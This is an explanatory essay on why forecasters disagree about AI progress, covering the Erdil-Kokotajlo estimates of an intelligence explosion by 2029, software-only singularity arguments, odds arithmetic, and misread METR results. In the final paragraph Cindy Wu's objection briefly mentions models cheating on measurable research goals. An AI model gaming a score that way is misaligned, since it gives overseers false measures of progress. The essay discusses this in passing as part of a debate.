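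In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who also takes part in the debate, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil says the main difference is how much each believes in a "software-only singularity", in which better AI uses a fixed supply of chips more efficiently to build still better AI, and the cycle repeats many times before it runs out. Erdil doesn't think the evidence for this is strong enough. Two people could therefore agree on how much AI speeds up research today and still disagree about what to expect in 2029.

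Erdil and Kokotajlo both acknowledge that the gap between their estimates is also smaller than it sounds. A 20% chance is odds of 1:4 and a 50% chance is odds of 1:1, so one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. It would move Kokotajlo to at least 80% if he gave it the same ratio.

### Disagreements about words

Some disagreements disappear once people say which quantity they mean. A commenter on Patel's essay, who uses AI at work every day, wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything in the economy. But Patel claims that AI is unusually good at the well-defined work that makes up much of AI research, and that better AI research would later improve AI at everything else. AI may have sped up AI research a lot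 but the commenter's work very little, so both could be right about the work they describe.

Misreading a minus sign can create a false disagreement. The original programmers who returned for METR's second trial went from a slowdown to an estimated time saving, which METR wrote as "-18%". The review *Vibe Coding* states that the second trial left the estimate for the original programmers "essentially unchanged". This is probably because the minus sign was misread as another slowdown. A reader who relied on the review would wrongly conclude that a year of better tools had made no difference.

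Similarly, many readers took METR's original time-horizon paper to be about all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a computer can grade. METR says it wishes it had made that limit clearer in places such as its blog post.

Ruth and Owen should each give a number for the same quantity before arguing about the evidence. If Ruth says 5x for writing code and Owen says 1.3x for the overall pace of AI progress, they may not disagree. But if they still say 3x and 1.2x when both mean the speed of research, they disagree about how much AI speeds up research.

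Cindy Wu raises another objection to Patel's essay. She argues that improving a score is the easy part, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into something a computer can measure without letting the model cheat. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel and Wu mean the same thing by AI research, so clearer definitions won't settle their disagreement. Who is right depends on whether models that improve on those measures also become better at work that nobody knows how to score.
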